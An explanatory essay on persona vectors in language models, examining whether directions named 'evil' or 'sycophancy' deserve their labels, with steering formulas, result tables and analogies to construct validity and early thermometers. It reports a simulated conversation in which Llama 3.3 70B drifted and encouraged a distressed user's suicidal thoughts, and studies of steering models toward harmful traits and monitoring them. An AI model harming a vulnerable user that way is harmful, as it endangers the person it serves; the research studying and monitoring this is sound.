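# Naming directions in language models after the trait words used to find them

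## How a trait direction is found and given its name

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before producing each token, the model does a long calculation, and anyone with access to its internals can record the intermediate numbers. Researchers have found patterns in these numbers that go with character traits in the output, such as malice or flattery. They describe such a pattern as a direction, a line in the space of the model's internal states, and name it after the trait, as in the "evil" direction or the "sycophancy" direction. They then use the direction to change or measure the model's behaviour, so it matters a good deal whether the name is right.

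Researchers usually begin with a trait word, collect texts that fit it and texts that do not, and compare the model's internal states across the two groups. This method raises doubt about the names, because a critic can object that starting with the word guaranteed that the direction would be named after it. How serious this objection is depends on which steps use the word, and more steps use it than one might expect.

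### Activations, layers and directions

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For every token, the model keeps a list of numbers called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. This running total is usually called the residual stream, as in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026). There is one activation per token per layer, and "the activation at layer 16" means the list after layer 16 has added its result.

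A list of 4,096 numbers also marks a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, as two numbers mark a point on a map. A direction is a way of moving through that space, and researchers write it as a vector, another list of 4,096 numbers.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that concepts correspond to such directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace part of its appeal to a 2013 result about words. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same answer as subtracting "woman" from "man", as though one fixed step led from female to male. The modern version dates from 2022 and holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all features, while the weak form covers only some. Researchers have found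 counterexamples to the strong form, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Many papers in the survey use the hypothesis as a working assumption to justify their tools, and trait directions depend on it in the same way. Whether it also justifies giving a direction one particular name is a separate question.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the hypothesis as a sum. If a text involves concepts $C_1$ to $C_n$, and each has its own vector $c_i$, then the activation is

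$$h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

On this picture, isolating one concept is a matter of subtraction.

### Three formulas

To find a trait direction, researchers assemble a contrast set: one group of texts that show the trait, $D^+$, and one group that lack it, $D^-$. They average the activations at some layer $\ell$ over each group and subtract. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which applies the method to 53 traits, gives the formula as

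$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h_\ell(x)$$

where $h_\ell(x)$ is the average activation over the tokens of response $x$. The result is a difference-in-means vector. If activations really are sums of concept vectors, then whatever the two groups share cancels out, and what remains is

$$v_\ell = c_{\text{trait}} + (\text{average of everything else in } D^+) - (\text{average of everything else in } D^-)$$

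The last two terms vanish only if the trait is the only difference between the groups. In practice, the groups often differ in other ways too. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) prints the instructions used to produce a "passionate" vector. One instruction permits exclamation points and its counterpart forbids them, so the vector will partly reflect punctuation as well as passion.

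Steering means adding a multiple of the vector to the activation while the model is running:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

The researcher chooses $\alpha$. A positive value pushes the output towards the trait and a negative value pushes it away. Too large a magnitude ruins the text, and Izawa and colleagues found that this happens at smaller magnitudes when pushing towards an extreme trait than when pushing towards neutral behaviour.

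Projection runs the other way. It leaves the model alone and measures how far an activation already lies along the direction:

$$p = \frac{h_\ell \cdot v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell \rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and the bottom line is the vector's length. Researchers read the result as the amount of the trait present. An activation has a projection onto thousands of directions at once, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, so a high reading on one does not rule out a high reading on another.

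### The persona vector recipe

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi, Henry Sleight, Owain Evans and Jack Lindsey published *Persona Vectors*, which automated the procedure. A researcher supplies a trait's name and description, and language models do nearly all the rest. Many later papers reuse the method, and several reprint its materials.

The method starts with a trait word and a description of a few sentences. For "evil", the description that Izawa and colleagues reprint covers harming and manipulating humans out of malice and hatred, and taking satisfaction in their pain. This is narrower than the everyday word, which also includes cold indifference and cruelty for money. No later step revises the word or the description.

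Next a language model, the generator, turns the description into five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. One prompt in each pair calls for the trait and the other for its absence. The trait word itself appears in the prompts. In the set that Izawa and colleagues used, every trait prompt begins "You are a Evil assistant", and every opposing prompt begins "You are a helpful assistant". The vector therefore runs from helpful to evil, but it is named only after evil.

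*PERSONA* (2026) tried generator models of different makes and sizes and found that the resulting vectors still worked on Llama-3-8B. This suggests that the method doesn't depend on a particular generator. But because every generator worked from trait descriptions, the result is no evidence about whether a direction represents the trait it is named after.

The generator also writes questions, typically forty, half for building the vector and half for testing it. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, give an example for empathy: how would you support a close friend who has unexpectedly lost their job? The word "empathy" does not appear, but the trait description influenced the choice of situation. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) tells the generator not to name the trait in a question, although the generator's instructions still contain the name and the description.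 In a related experiment on 275 character roles, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a single list of 240 questions for every role, so the word for an individual role did not influence the questions.

The model under study then answers each of the twenty questions under each of the five instructions, making 100 combinations on each side. Researchers average activations over only the tokens of the answer, and an evil answer need not contain the word "evil". The word still affects the average because the activation at each token depends on all the text before it, including the instruction that describes the model as an evil assistant.

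Some answers fail to show the trait, so a second language model, the judge, scores each one from 0 to 100. The judge's prompt reuses the trait word and its description, asking whether the response "displays the trait: evil" and then paraphrasing the description. The judge also scores coherence, and researchers usually discard answers that score below 50 for it. From the answers meant to show the trait, they keep those that score at least 50 for the trait, and from the contrasting set, those that score less. Karny and colleagues used a judge and a generator from different companies so that no model would score its own work, but both models used the same definition of the trait. Generation and scoring are even more closely linked in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), where a single reply from Claude Sonnet 4 contains both the instruction pairs and the rubric for scoring the answers to them.

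The next step, subtracting the averages, is the only one in the standard recipe that uses neither the trait word nor its description. It is arithmetic on whatever remains after the earlier steps.

The subtraction gives one vector per layer, and the researcher has to choose among them. According to Izawa and colleagues, the original work tried every fourth layer and kept the ones where steering was most effective. In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) steered at each candidate layer with $\alpha = 2$ and took the layer with the highest trait score from the judge, provided that coherence stayed at 50 or above. The trait word therefore influences the choice of vector through the judge, which also helps to select the texts used to compute it. Chia and colleagues also dropped one trait because steering had little measurable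 effect on it. *Persona Matters* (2026) avoids the search by fixing the layer at about half the model's depth, so the trait word doesn't affect which layer is chosen.

In the last step, the researcher tests the vector by steering the model on the held-back questions, and a judge with the same kind of prompt scores the output for the trait. If the score rises, the vector keeps the name. This step is meant to confirm the name, but it uses the trait word again. *LLM Persona Unlearning* changes the test slightly by requiring new instructions that avoid the exact trait word, but the generator still writes them from the trait's name and description.

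Izawa and colleagues tested the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, by showing three people pairs of answers and asking which of the two had more of the trait. The people agreed with the judge in 92.8% of cases. These were easy cases, since one answer in each pair had scored above 80 and the other between 10 and 30. The people were also told which trait to look for, so their agreement shows that the judge applies the word roughly as people do, but doesn't show whether the word is the best description of what changed. The judge's scores can also be too high. In one example from the same paper, a model steered hard towards humour answered a question about recycling with little more than the word "like" over and over, and the judge scored the answer 0.3 for coherence and 55.9 for humour.

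### The settings of one later study

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) follow the recipe closely in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* and report their settings in full. They studied Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, a similar model from Alibaba. For each trait, they used 20 questions, five instructions that encouraged the trait and five that discouraged it. They generated ten answers for each pairing of question and instruction, which gave 1,000 answers on each side before filtering. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers, with cut-offs at 50. They steered at layer 16 in Llama and layer 20 in Qwen, tried five strengths for each, and kept the one with the highest trait score among those with a coherence of at least 70. The scores below are averages over 200 answers.

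| Trait | Model | Trait score, no steering | Trait score, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | Llama | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Evil | Qwen | 0.0 | 8.6 |
| Hallucination | Llama | 17.0 | 61.5 |
| Hallucination | Qwen | 11.5 | 89.0 |
| Sycophancy | Llama | 3.6 | 63.9 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen | 4.4 | 90.5 |

Adding the "evil" vector has surprisingly little effect here, at least at strengths that leave the text readable. Subtracting it had a larger effect when the researchers instructed the models to be evil, lowering the score from 95.4 to 58.7 in Llama and from 69.9 to 12.8 in Qwen.

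Perin and colleagues, who developed a way to turn such vectors into permanent changes to a model's weights, also ran a test that does not depend on the trait description. They tried the edited Llama on benchmarks that other researchers had written for other purposes. On Moral Stories, a test of moral judgement, the unedited model scored 50.1. Adding the "evil" edit lowered the score to 45.7, and subtracting it raised the score to 55.5. Across all the benchmarks, 11 of 12 scores moved in the expected direction. The edit does not seem to make the model worse at everything, since in the main experiments it did not change the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The benchmark results are better evidence for the name than another rating from the same judge, but they are not conclusive, because a direction for playing the villain in a story might also lower a moral judgement score.

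### What the vectors are for

Moskvoretskii and colleagues list three uses of persona vectors: steering a model's output, monitoring the model during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of texts), and filtering unsafe training data.

Steering can suppress a trait or bring it out. Chia and colleagues combined vectors that bring out traits such as "romanticizing loss and attachment" to build deliberately harmful chatbots on which they could test protective instructions for users in a mental health crisis.

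Monitoring works by projecting a model's activations onto a direction. Lu and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector between a model's ordinary answers and its answers when playing a character, and tracked the projection onto that vector during a conversation. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in distress. The projection drifted away from the values typical of its ordinary answers, and the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Holding the activations within a normal range reduced the harm.

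A developer can use the same measurement to filter training data before the model learns from it, by projecting the activations that each candidate text produces onto the "evil" direction and setting aside texts that lie far along it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* uses trait vectors during training to help shape the reward that the model receives for its answers.

All of these uses assume that the label is accurate, and some findings depend on the same assumption. Karny and colleagues built an interface that projects a user's custom instructions for a chatbot onto persona vectors and displays the result as a personality profile. They report that users misjudged their chatbots on 11 of 15 traits. They treated the projection as the correct answer, so the users were wrong only if the vectors measure the traits they are named after.

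## What the charge of circularity claims

The charge is that a researcher who starts with the word "evil" and finishes with a direction called "evil" may have learned nothing about whether the model has any such category. As an argument, it runs like this:

1. The trait word selects the contrast set.
2. The vector is whatever differs on average between the two groups in that set, including differences that have nothing to do with the trait.
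3. The judge that scores the steered answers uses the same description of the trait as the generator that wrote the instructions and questions.
4. So a rise in the judge's score cannot show that the model itself uses the category.

The premises are mostly right, but the ones about selection and the judge prove less than they seem to.

### How far each premise holds

The trait word determines which answers the researcher compares, but it doesn't determine the result, because the activations come from the model and may not differ in any consistent way between the two sets of answers. However, subtracting one set's average activations from the other's would give a nonzero vector even if the researcher had split the answers at random, because two averages are almost never identical.

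A boundary also shows little by separating the answers the researcher used to draw it. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, point out that in a space of 100 dimensions a flat boundary can always separate two groups totalling 100 points, even if the points are random. Language model activations have thousands of dimensions, so a researcher with a thousand answers on each side could expect to find a perfect boundary whatever the answers were about. The evidence has to come from answers the researcher did not use to make the vector.

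The premise about averages is true, since it describes the subtraction. Any habit that goes with playing a villain will end up in the "evil" vector.

The premise about the judge is also accurate, but a shared description does not guarantee a high score. *PERSONA* used the recipe to build vectors for ten personality traits and steered a model with each one at several strengths. These are the judge's scores out of 100 for five of the traits, on questions that played no part in building the vectors:

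| Trait | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |

Steering made the model very careless but hardly self-interested. (Dependability scores had no room to rise.) Every trait had a judge with a matching rubric, so a matching rubric alone cannot produce a high score.

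*PERSONA* attributes the failure on self-interest to safety training, which supposedly makes the model resist antisocial traits. That explanation fits the label "self-interested" better than the trait's published description, which covers being competitive, sceptical and direct, and valuing independence over conformity. Developers seem to have little reason to train a model to avoid those things, so the vector may instead have failed to capture the trait.

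### Three claims behind one label

Someone who calls a direction the "evil" vector might mean any of the following:

- Adding the vector makes the model produce answers that people call evil.
- The vector represents evil, so an activation's projection onto it shows how much evil is present, and not how much of something else.
- Evil is a category that the model's own processing uses. The model computes something that corresponds to evil and relies on the result when it produces text.

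The charge of circularity barely weakens the claim about outputs. That claim is that the answers fit a description, so a judge given that description is the right one to use. The judge might misapply the description, but people can check for that by reading the answers. The best reply to the charge starts from this claim. The procedure could have failed, and when it succeeds on new questions, the researcher has found a real way to change the model's behaviour.

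Some of the effects also appear on tests made independently of the trait descriptions. *PERSONA* tried its vectors on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that other researchers had compiled to test whether models refuse. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe responses to 25.3% of the requests. The "careless" vector raised this to 29.1% and the "inventive" vector to 29.8%, while the "nervous" vector lowered it to 21.1%. The changes are modest, but the rubrics cannot have caused them. The results also count slightly against the labels, since few people would have guessed from the words alone that inventiveness would weaken refusals more than carelessness.

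Predictions about training would count in the same way. Suppose a developer projects a batch of training texts onto the "evil" vector and predicts that the batch will make the model more malicious. That prediction could turn out to be wrong once the model is trained. If such predictions were repeatedly correct, that would be a discovery about how models change, whatever the vector was called.

The charge of circularity mainly weakens the claim about what a vector represents. A vector for acting like a villain, or for ignoring the usual rules, could pass the same steering test as a vector for evil, so the test can't distinguish between them.

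The claim about the model's own processing needs even more evidence. A projection could be an accurate guide to evil even if no later step in the model uses it. The charge does not refute this claim, since the model may well use a category of evil in its processing. But the steering results could look the same if it didn't.

### A toy model with no axis for evil

Imagine a model whose activations contain only three numbers: how cruel an answer is, how theatrical its tone is, and how much it uses the word "evil". Nothing in this model corresponds to evil as such. A researcher follows the recipe and finds that the helpful answers average (0, 0, 0). The evil answers, which involve a lot of cackling, average (2, 3, 1). The difference in means is therefore

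$$v = (2, 3, 1), \qquad \lVert v \rVert = \sqrt{2^2 + 3^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{14} \approx 3.74$$

The direction $v$ passes the steering test. Adding it to a neutral activation raises cruelty by 2, so a judge with a rubric about harm and malice gives the new answer a higher score. The claim about outputs is therefore true of this model, but the claim about its processing is false because the model has no category of evil to use.

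Measurement goes worse. Take an answer at (0, 3, 0), in which a pantomime villain gives kind and sensible advice about a mortgage, and another at (2, 0, 0), a plainly worded message meant to hurt. Their projections are

$$\frac{0 \cdot 2 + 3 \cdot 3 + 0 \cdot 1}{\sqrt{14}} \approx 2.41 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2 \cdot 2 + 0 \cdot 3 + 0 \cdot 1}{\sqrt{14}} \approx 1.07$$

The kind answer has more than twice the "evil" reading of the cruel one, because the vector contains more theatrical tone than cruelty.

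An error like this would carry over into personality scores. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use persona vectors to grade models on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology. They prompt the model to show a trait and then to avoid it, and the judge's average scores for the two sets of answers become the ends of a scale, $s_{\text{pos}}$ and $s_{\text{neg}}$. Next they give the model a neutral prompt and work out how far its average activation lies along the vector from the "avoid" end to the "show" end, as a fraction $c$ between 0 and 1. The model's grade is

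$$s = s_{\text{neg}} + c\,(s_{\text{pos}} - s_{\text{neg}})$$

The trait description thus fixes both ends of the scale and the line between them. Suppose the two ends for "evil" in the toy model are 90 and 10. If the model's neutral answers were theatrical but kind, at (0, 3, 0), then $c$ would be 9/14 and the grade would be 61. If they were cruel but not theatrical, at (2, 0, 0), the grade would be 33. Ma and colleagues show that their grades are more stable than questionnaire scores when the wording of the questions changes. But stability doesn't correct a wrong vector, and a kind, theatrical model could get a grade of 61 for "evil" however the questions were worded.

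The researcher could improve the vector by comparing cruel theatrical answers with kind theatrical answers. Tone would then cancel out and leave (2, 0, 1), which gives the kind mortgage advice a reading of 0 and the cruel message a reading of 1.79. However, the researcher would first have to suspect that theatrical tone was affecting the vector, and a real model's activations have no labelled axes. The new vector still has a component for the word "evil", because nobody thought to control for it.

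### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about their own methods. Kriegeskorte and colleagues use the term "double dipping" for selecting part of a data set and then analysing that part with the same data, when the selection could bias the result. They examined all 134 functional MRI (brain scan) studies that five prestigious journals published in 2008 and found double dipping in at least 42% of them.

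To show how badly this can go wrong, Kriegeskorte and colleagues took scans of people who were looking at pictures of objects. In one task people judged whether the object was animate, and in the other whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scans to pick out the spots in one brain region that responded differently between conditions, then tested whether the activity in those spots revealed which task a person was doing. It seemed to, with an accuracy above 90%, where guessing would give 50%. But random numbers put through the same steps gave about the same accuracy. Once the researchers kept the selection separate from the test, accuracy on the task fell to chance.

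The persona vector recipe mostly avoids this problem because it tests vectors on new questions. *PERSONA* has a small leak, since it used held-back questions both to compare layers by trait score and to produce its main results. This probably made little difference. Layer 20 averaged 71.4 across the ten traits and the next best layer averaged 56.9, and a gap that wide among five candidate layers is unlikely to be luck.

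*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) describes another kind of circularity, which new questions do not prevent. It comes from existing knowledge rather than noise. A researcher tests a new idea against a weak alternative, the idea easily does better, and the researcher presents as a discovery something that people already knew under another name.

Rubinov invents a property called "cosmicity", meaning resemblance to the universe. Brains have a lot of it because, like the universe, they consist of billions of interacting parts arranged in space. A brain would easily score higher on cosmicity than a simple random network, but neuroscientists would learn nothing new about its structure from this. Rubinov estimates that this kind of error has affected more than three thousand studies in network neuroscience over a decade. The remedy is to compare the new idea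 with a benchmark that includes every feature already known to matter and is otherwise as random as possible.

Showing that steering with an "evil" vector has some effect is a weak test of the label. A better test would also compare it with vectors made from answers that are theatrical, rude or disobedient but not evil. The researcher would keep the label only if the "evil" vector did something that these others could not.

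Rubinov defines a circular analysis as one that tests an idea in a way that almost always leads the researcher to accept it. By that standard, steering tests are not circular when used to support claims about a model's outputs, as the weak result for self-interest shows. They are much closer to circular when used to support claims about what the model represents, because almost any vector that raised the judge's score would have kept its name.

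### Construct validity

Personality tests are also meant to measure things that nobody can observe directly, and psychologists have spent decades studying how to check them. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes four kinds of validity. A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast something the tester cares about, such as job performance, and concurrent validity if they match another measure taken at about the same time. It has content validity if its questions are a fair sample of the subject. All three depend on a standard that the tester already accepts. Construct validity is for cases where no available standard is good enough, and the tester has to ask which interpretation best explains the scores.

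They give the example of a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but someone who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to deal with rival explanations, such as academic ambition. More facts can help decide between them. If the scores also go with how badly people think while receiving painful electric shocks, but have almost no relation to social class or career aims, anxiety would explain the pattern and ambition would not.

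Cronbach and Meehl call the set of laws that connect a trait to observations, and to other traits, a nomological network. They give more weight to successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour than to many predictions of the same kind. The usual evidence for a persona vector is narrow by this standard, because it consists of answers to twenty questions that one model wrote from one description.

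People using a label must also agree on what it means. If one psychologist takes "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same result can persuade one and not the other. The recipe's narrow description of "evil" can lead to the same disagreement.

Like AI researchers, psychologists often neglect these checks. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice and that nobody knows whether many popular measures are valid.

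Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, add that a score always reflects the measurement method as well as the trait. In results they reprint from a 1934 study of schoolchildren, the children's ratings of one another for courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings for honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy scores on a word-association test. The ratings probably captured a general opinion of each child more than any particular virtue. To separate trait from method, a researcher has to measure several traits in several ways. Different measures of one trait should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should not agree too closely (discriminant validity).

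Persona vectors also share a method, since each comes from a model following an instruction to behave in a particular way. Every persona vector could therefore contain some of the direction that Lu and colleagues found between ordinary answers and answers in character. If the vectors for "evil" and "sycophantic" were similar, that might be because both came from a model playing a part.

*PERSONA* includes a limited discriminant check. It kept the strength of the "outgoing" vector at 1 and raised the "compassionate" vector from −1 to 2. The judge's score for agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while the score for extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. So the "compassionate" vector does not raise every trait at once. But the check covered only one pair of traits and used one scoring method, and it leaves open whether the vector represents compassion or something close to it, such as politeness.

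### Human raters

*PERSONA* also tries to answer worries about circular evaluation with human ratings. Three experts with doctorates and a background in personality psychology rated 200 answers, twenty for each of ten traits, on a scale from 1 to 5. The answers came from models at four steering strengths, and the experts could not see which strength was used for each answer. Their average ratings correlated at 0.91 with those of GPT-4.1-mini, the original judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a judge from a different company, agreed with the experts equally well.

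This is better evidence about outputs than the easy comparisons that Izawa and colleagues gave their raters. But the experts used the same rubric as the judge, so they too were answering a question that already contained the trait.

In the toy model, three experts with a rubric for evil would notice the rise in cruelty and agree with the judge. None would report the larger rise in theatrical tone, because the rubric doesn't cover it. Campbell and Fiske call agreement between very similar methods reliability, and agreement between very different methods validity. When experts and a language model read the same answers with the same rubric, their agreement is much closer to reliability.

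Cronbach and Meehl similarly argue that an expert's opinion is not automatically the right standard for judging a test. In their hypothetical example, a test for "compulsive rigidity" has patients count dots, and the results are checked against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated one easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. But counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening a blotter.

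A researcher could test whether the trait word is the right category by showing people steered and unsteered answers, without naming a trait, and asking them to describe the difference. A description such as "more malicious" would support the label "evil" without relying on the word used to find the direction, while "more like a cartoon villain" would identify a quality that ratings for evil could not reveal.

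### How thermometers got past the same problem

A measure can recover from a circular start. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of the same name, describes a problem early thermometer makers faced. They wanted to know the temperature, $X$, but could only see the height of a liquid in a tube, $Y$. To infer $X$ from $Y$, they needed a law, $X = f(Y)$, which they could not test without already knowing $X$. Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers agreed at 0 and 100 degrees, because their makers had set them to, but when the mercury thermometer showed 50, the alcohol one showed 44 and the water one 26.

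A researcher could avoid this problem by defining "evil" as whatever the "evil" vector measures, so that the label could not be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, operationalists hold that the procedure for measuring a quantity shapes the meaning of its name, while realists think that measurement estimates a property that exists independently of us. A strict operationalist could accept this definition of "evil", just as they could accept that each liquid defines its own kind of temperature. But a developer who wants to catch a malicious model needs the ordinary meaning of the word.

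In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find the best liquid for thermometers by mixing hot and cold water and comparing the thermometers' readings with the temperature he calculated for the mixture. Mercury came closest. However, the calculation assumed that each extra degree takes the same amount of heat, which John Dalton and others disputed, so De Luc was relying on a theory as uncertain as the thermometers he was testing.

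In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a test that needed much less theory, which was to check whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. An object can have only one temperature at a time, so a type of thermometer cannot be reliable if thermometers of that type give different readings. When an air thermometer showed 350 degrees, one mercury thermometer showed 360.5 and another, made with different glass, showed 354. Two air thermometers with air at different densities never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to about 340. This didn't prove that air thermometers were correct, but it did show that they passed a test that mercury thermometers failed.

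Researchers could apply Regnault's test to persona vectors by building several "evil" vectors from different sets of questions and checking whether they rank new texts in the same order. Different rankings would be strong evidence against the label, while matching rankings would support it less if all the vectors came from one description of the trait.

The essay *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, by a staff member at the AI evaluation organisation METR, argues that agreement between measures suggests a single underlying property, especially if the measures differ in design. A footnote warns that two separate properties can produce the same agreement if they rise and fall together in the cases tested, as cruelty and theatrical tone do in the toy model. The essay favours comparing measures over naming a property first and then trying to locate it, which is how the persona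 vector recipe works.

Cronbach and Meehl also use thermometers as an example of what they call the "bootstraps" effect. People first judged heat by touch, and a thermometer that disagreed wildly with touch would have been useless. But thermometers turned out to be more consistent than touch. They gave nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material, and physicists eventually developed a theory that explained why mercury expands. People then trusted the thermometer when it disagreed with touch. Psychologists likewise first checked intelligence tests against teachers' opinions and later trusted the tests over the teachers.

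In work on persona vectors so far, a low score from the judge can lead a researcher to discard a vector, but not to revise the trait word. To use the vector to refine "evil" as people used the thermometer to refine "hot", a researcher would have to let the results change the word as well. For example, if the readings were high for pantomime villains and low for quiet cruelty, the researcher would have to rename the vector, or divide "evil" into several categories and test each one on new data.

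## An "evil" vector that the model described as dread

Asking the model is one way to get a label that doesn't come from the researcher. In an experiment posted online in 2026, a researcher rebuilt the persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, taught the model a new word for the effect of each vector, and asked it what the words meant. The model described its word for the "evil" vector mainly in terms of dread.

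The "evil" vector had done well on the usual tests. The researcher used the same code, prompts and judge as the original work, and the steered answers averaged 92.89 out of 100 for evil. When the researcher ran those answers through the unmodified model, the activations lay much further along the vector than they did for normal answers. Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, a short public account of the method, presents success at steering as confirmation of a vector, and by that standard the name "evil" was justified.

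The score is far above the 8.6 that Perin and colleagues reported for Qwen, probably because the researcher steered harder than they allowed themselves to. The answers were somewhat incoherent, so the model's descriptions of its own behaviour during steering were too odd to trust. The researcher avoided this problem by teaching the model a new word, then switching the steering off before asking about it.

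### Neologism learning

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) proposed adding new words, or neologisms, to language models. Their premise is that people and models have different concepts, so a familiar word may not mean the same thing to both.

Before its first layer, a model looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. Neologism learning adds a new token and trains only its embedding. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) uses this method on Mistral 7B, where each new word's embedding has 4,096 numbers.

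Each training example has a question, such as "How do I get promoted?", followed by "Give me a ~z answer", where ~z is the new token. It also has one answer that shows the intended quality, $y^+$, and one that does not, $y^-$. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, adjust the embedding to reduce a loss that Park and colleagues write in a form equivalent to

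$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r^+ - r^-)\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta\, r^+\big), \qquad r^{\pm} = \log \frac{P(y^{\pm})}{P_0(y^{\pm})}$$

Here $P$ is the probability the model gives an answer with the current embedding, and $P_0$ is the probability before training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant the researcher chooses. The loss falls when the new word makes $y^+$ more likely relative to $y^-$, and when it makes $y^+$ more likely in absolute terms. The dread experiment used a loss from the same family.

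These examples do not define the word. Afterwards, the researcher asks the model for synonyms or a description and writes the first few words of the reply for the model to continue. Without this opening, Qwen often treated the new token as a typing error.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained seven new words in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google. To check a description of a word, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and see whether it has the same effect, a method they call plug-in evaluation. They scored the effect on a scale where 0% is the model's ordinary behaviour and 100% matches the training examples. The words themselves averaged 92%, long descriptions that a second model put together from the answers to twelve questions averaged 83%, and the most common single-word synonyms averaged 25%. A one-word label such as "dread" therefore probably leaves out a good deal.

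### Dread, warmth and mysticism

For each trait, the researcher trained one token on the prompted answers used to make the vector and another on the steered answers.

The model's replies about the "evil" token from the prompted answers were about evil, as expected. The researcher asked in many ways about the token from the steered answers and had a language model condense the replies into one instruction, which mostly described masochistic existential dread, with a little evil. For the corresponding sycophancy token, the replies described warmth, and the synonyms included "smitten" and "head-over-heels", which suggest a new infatuation more than calculated flattery. For the hallucination token, the replies described mysticism.

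With the dread token in the prompt, Qwen's answers scored 80.21 for evil. They were more coherent than the steered answers and lay more than two standard deviations further along the "evil" vector. The researcher saw broadly the same pattern across several training runs, steering strengths and traits. The steered answers scored higher for evil, however, so the judge and the projection ranked the two sets differently.

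One possible explanation is that any method would have worked better on text the steered model had written. To test this, the researcher computed a new difference-in-means vector from the steered answers. It behaved much like the old one but made the text less coherent, so the new text alone did not explain the result. The researcher suspects that steered answers contain subtle traces of how the vector interacts with the model, and that training a token picks these up, but has no formal explanation.

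The dread could also have been a side effect of steering. Strong steering damages the text, and damaged text might read as despairing whatever the vector represents. To test whether the direction was related to dread, the researcher needed answers expressing dread from an unsteered model.

### Separating dread from evil

The researcher wrote a detailed prompt telling the unsteered model to be dreadful but not evil. Its answers lay about as far along the "evil" vector as the steered answers, but their average score for evil was 18.71, compared with 92.89. A further prompt reversed the instruction and asked for answers that were evil but not dreadful. With ordinary answers included, this gives most of a two-by-two design, in which each quality can be present or absent:

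| Answers | Projection if the vector represents only evil | Projection if it represents only dread | Observed projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither evil nor dreadful | Low | Low | Low |
| Evil but not dreadful | High | Low | High |
| Dreadful but not evil | Low | High | High, slightly more so |
| Both | High | High | High for steered answers, the nearest case |

The two middle rows are the informative ones, because the labels make opposite predictions there. Each label gets one of them wrong. To put this as a formula, let $E$ be 1 for evil answers and 0 for the rest, and let $D$ do the same for dread. If the two qualities simply add up, the average projection is

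$$\bar{p} = b + eE + dD$$

where $b$ is the reading for ordinary answers. A pure evil vector would have $d = 0$ and a pure dread vector would have $e = 0$. The experiment suggests that neither is zero. The steered answers can't show whether the effects really do add up, since they came from steering and not from a prompt. For that, the last row needs a prompt as detailed as the other two that asks for both qualities.

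The researcher concludes that this is better described as a dread vector, which leads to evil when the model is free to choose how to express the dread. The researcher treats dread as primary because the dreadful answers projected slightly more strongly onto the vector than the evil ones did. But the dread prompt may have produced extremely dreadful answers while the evil prompt produced only moderately evil ones. In that case, the dreadful answers could have the higher projection even if the vector were more sensitive to evil. Comparing the two fairly would require scores for dread as well as for evil.

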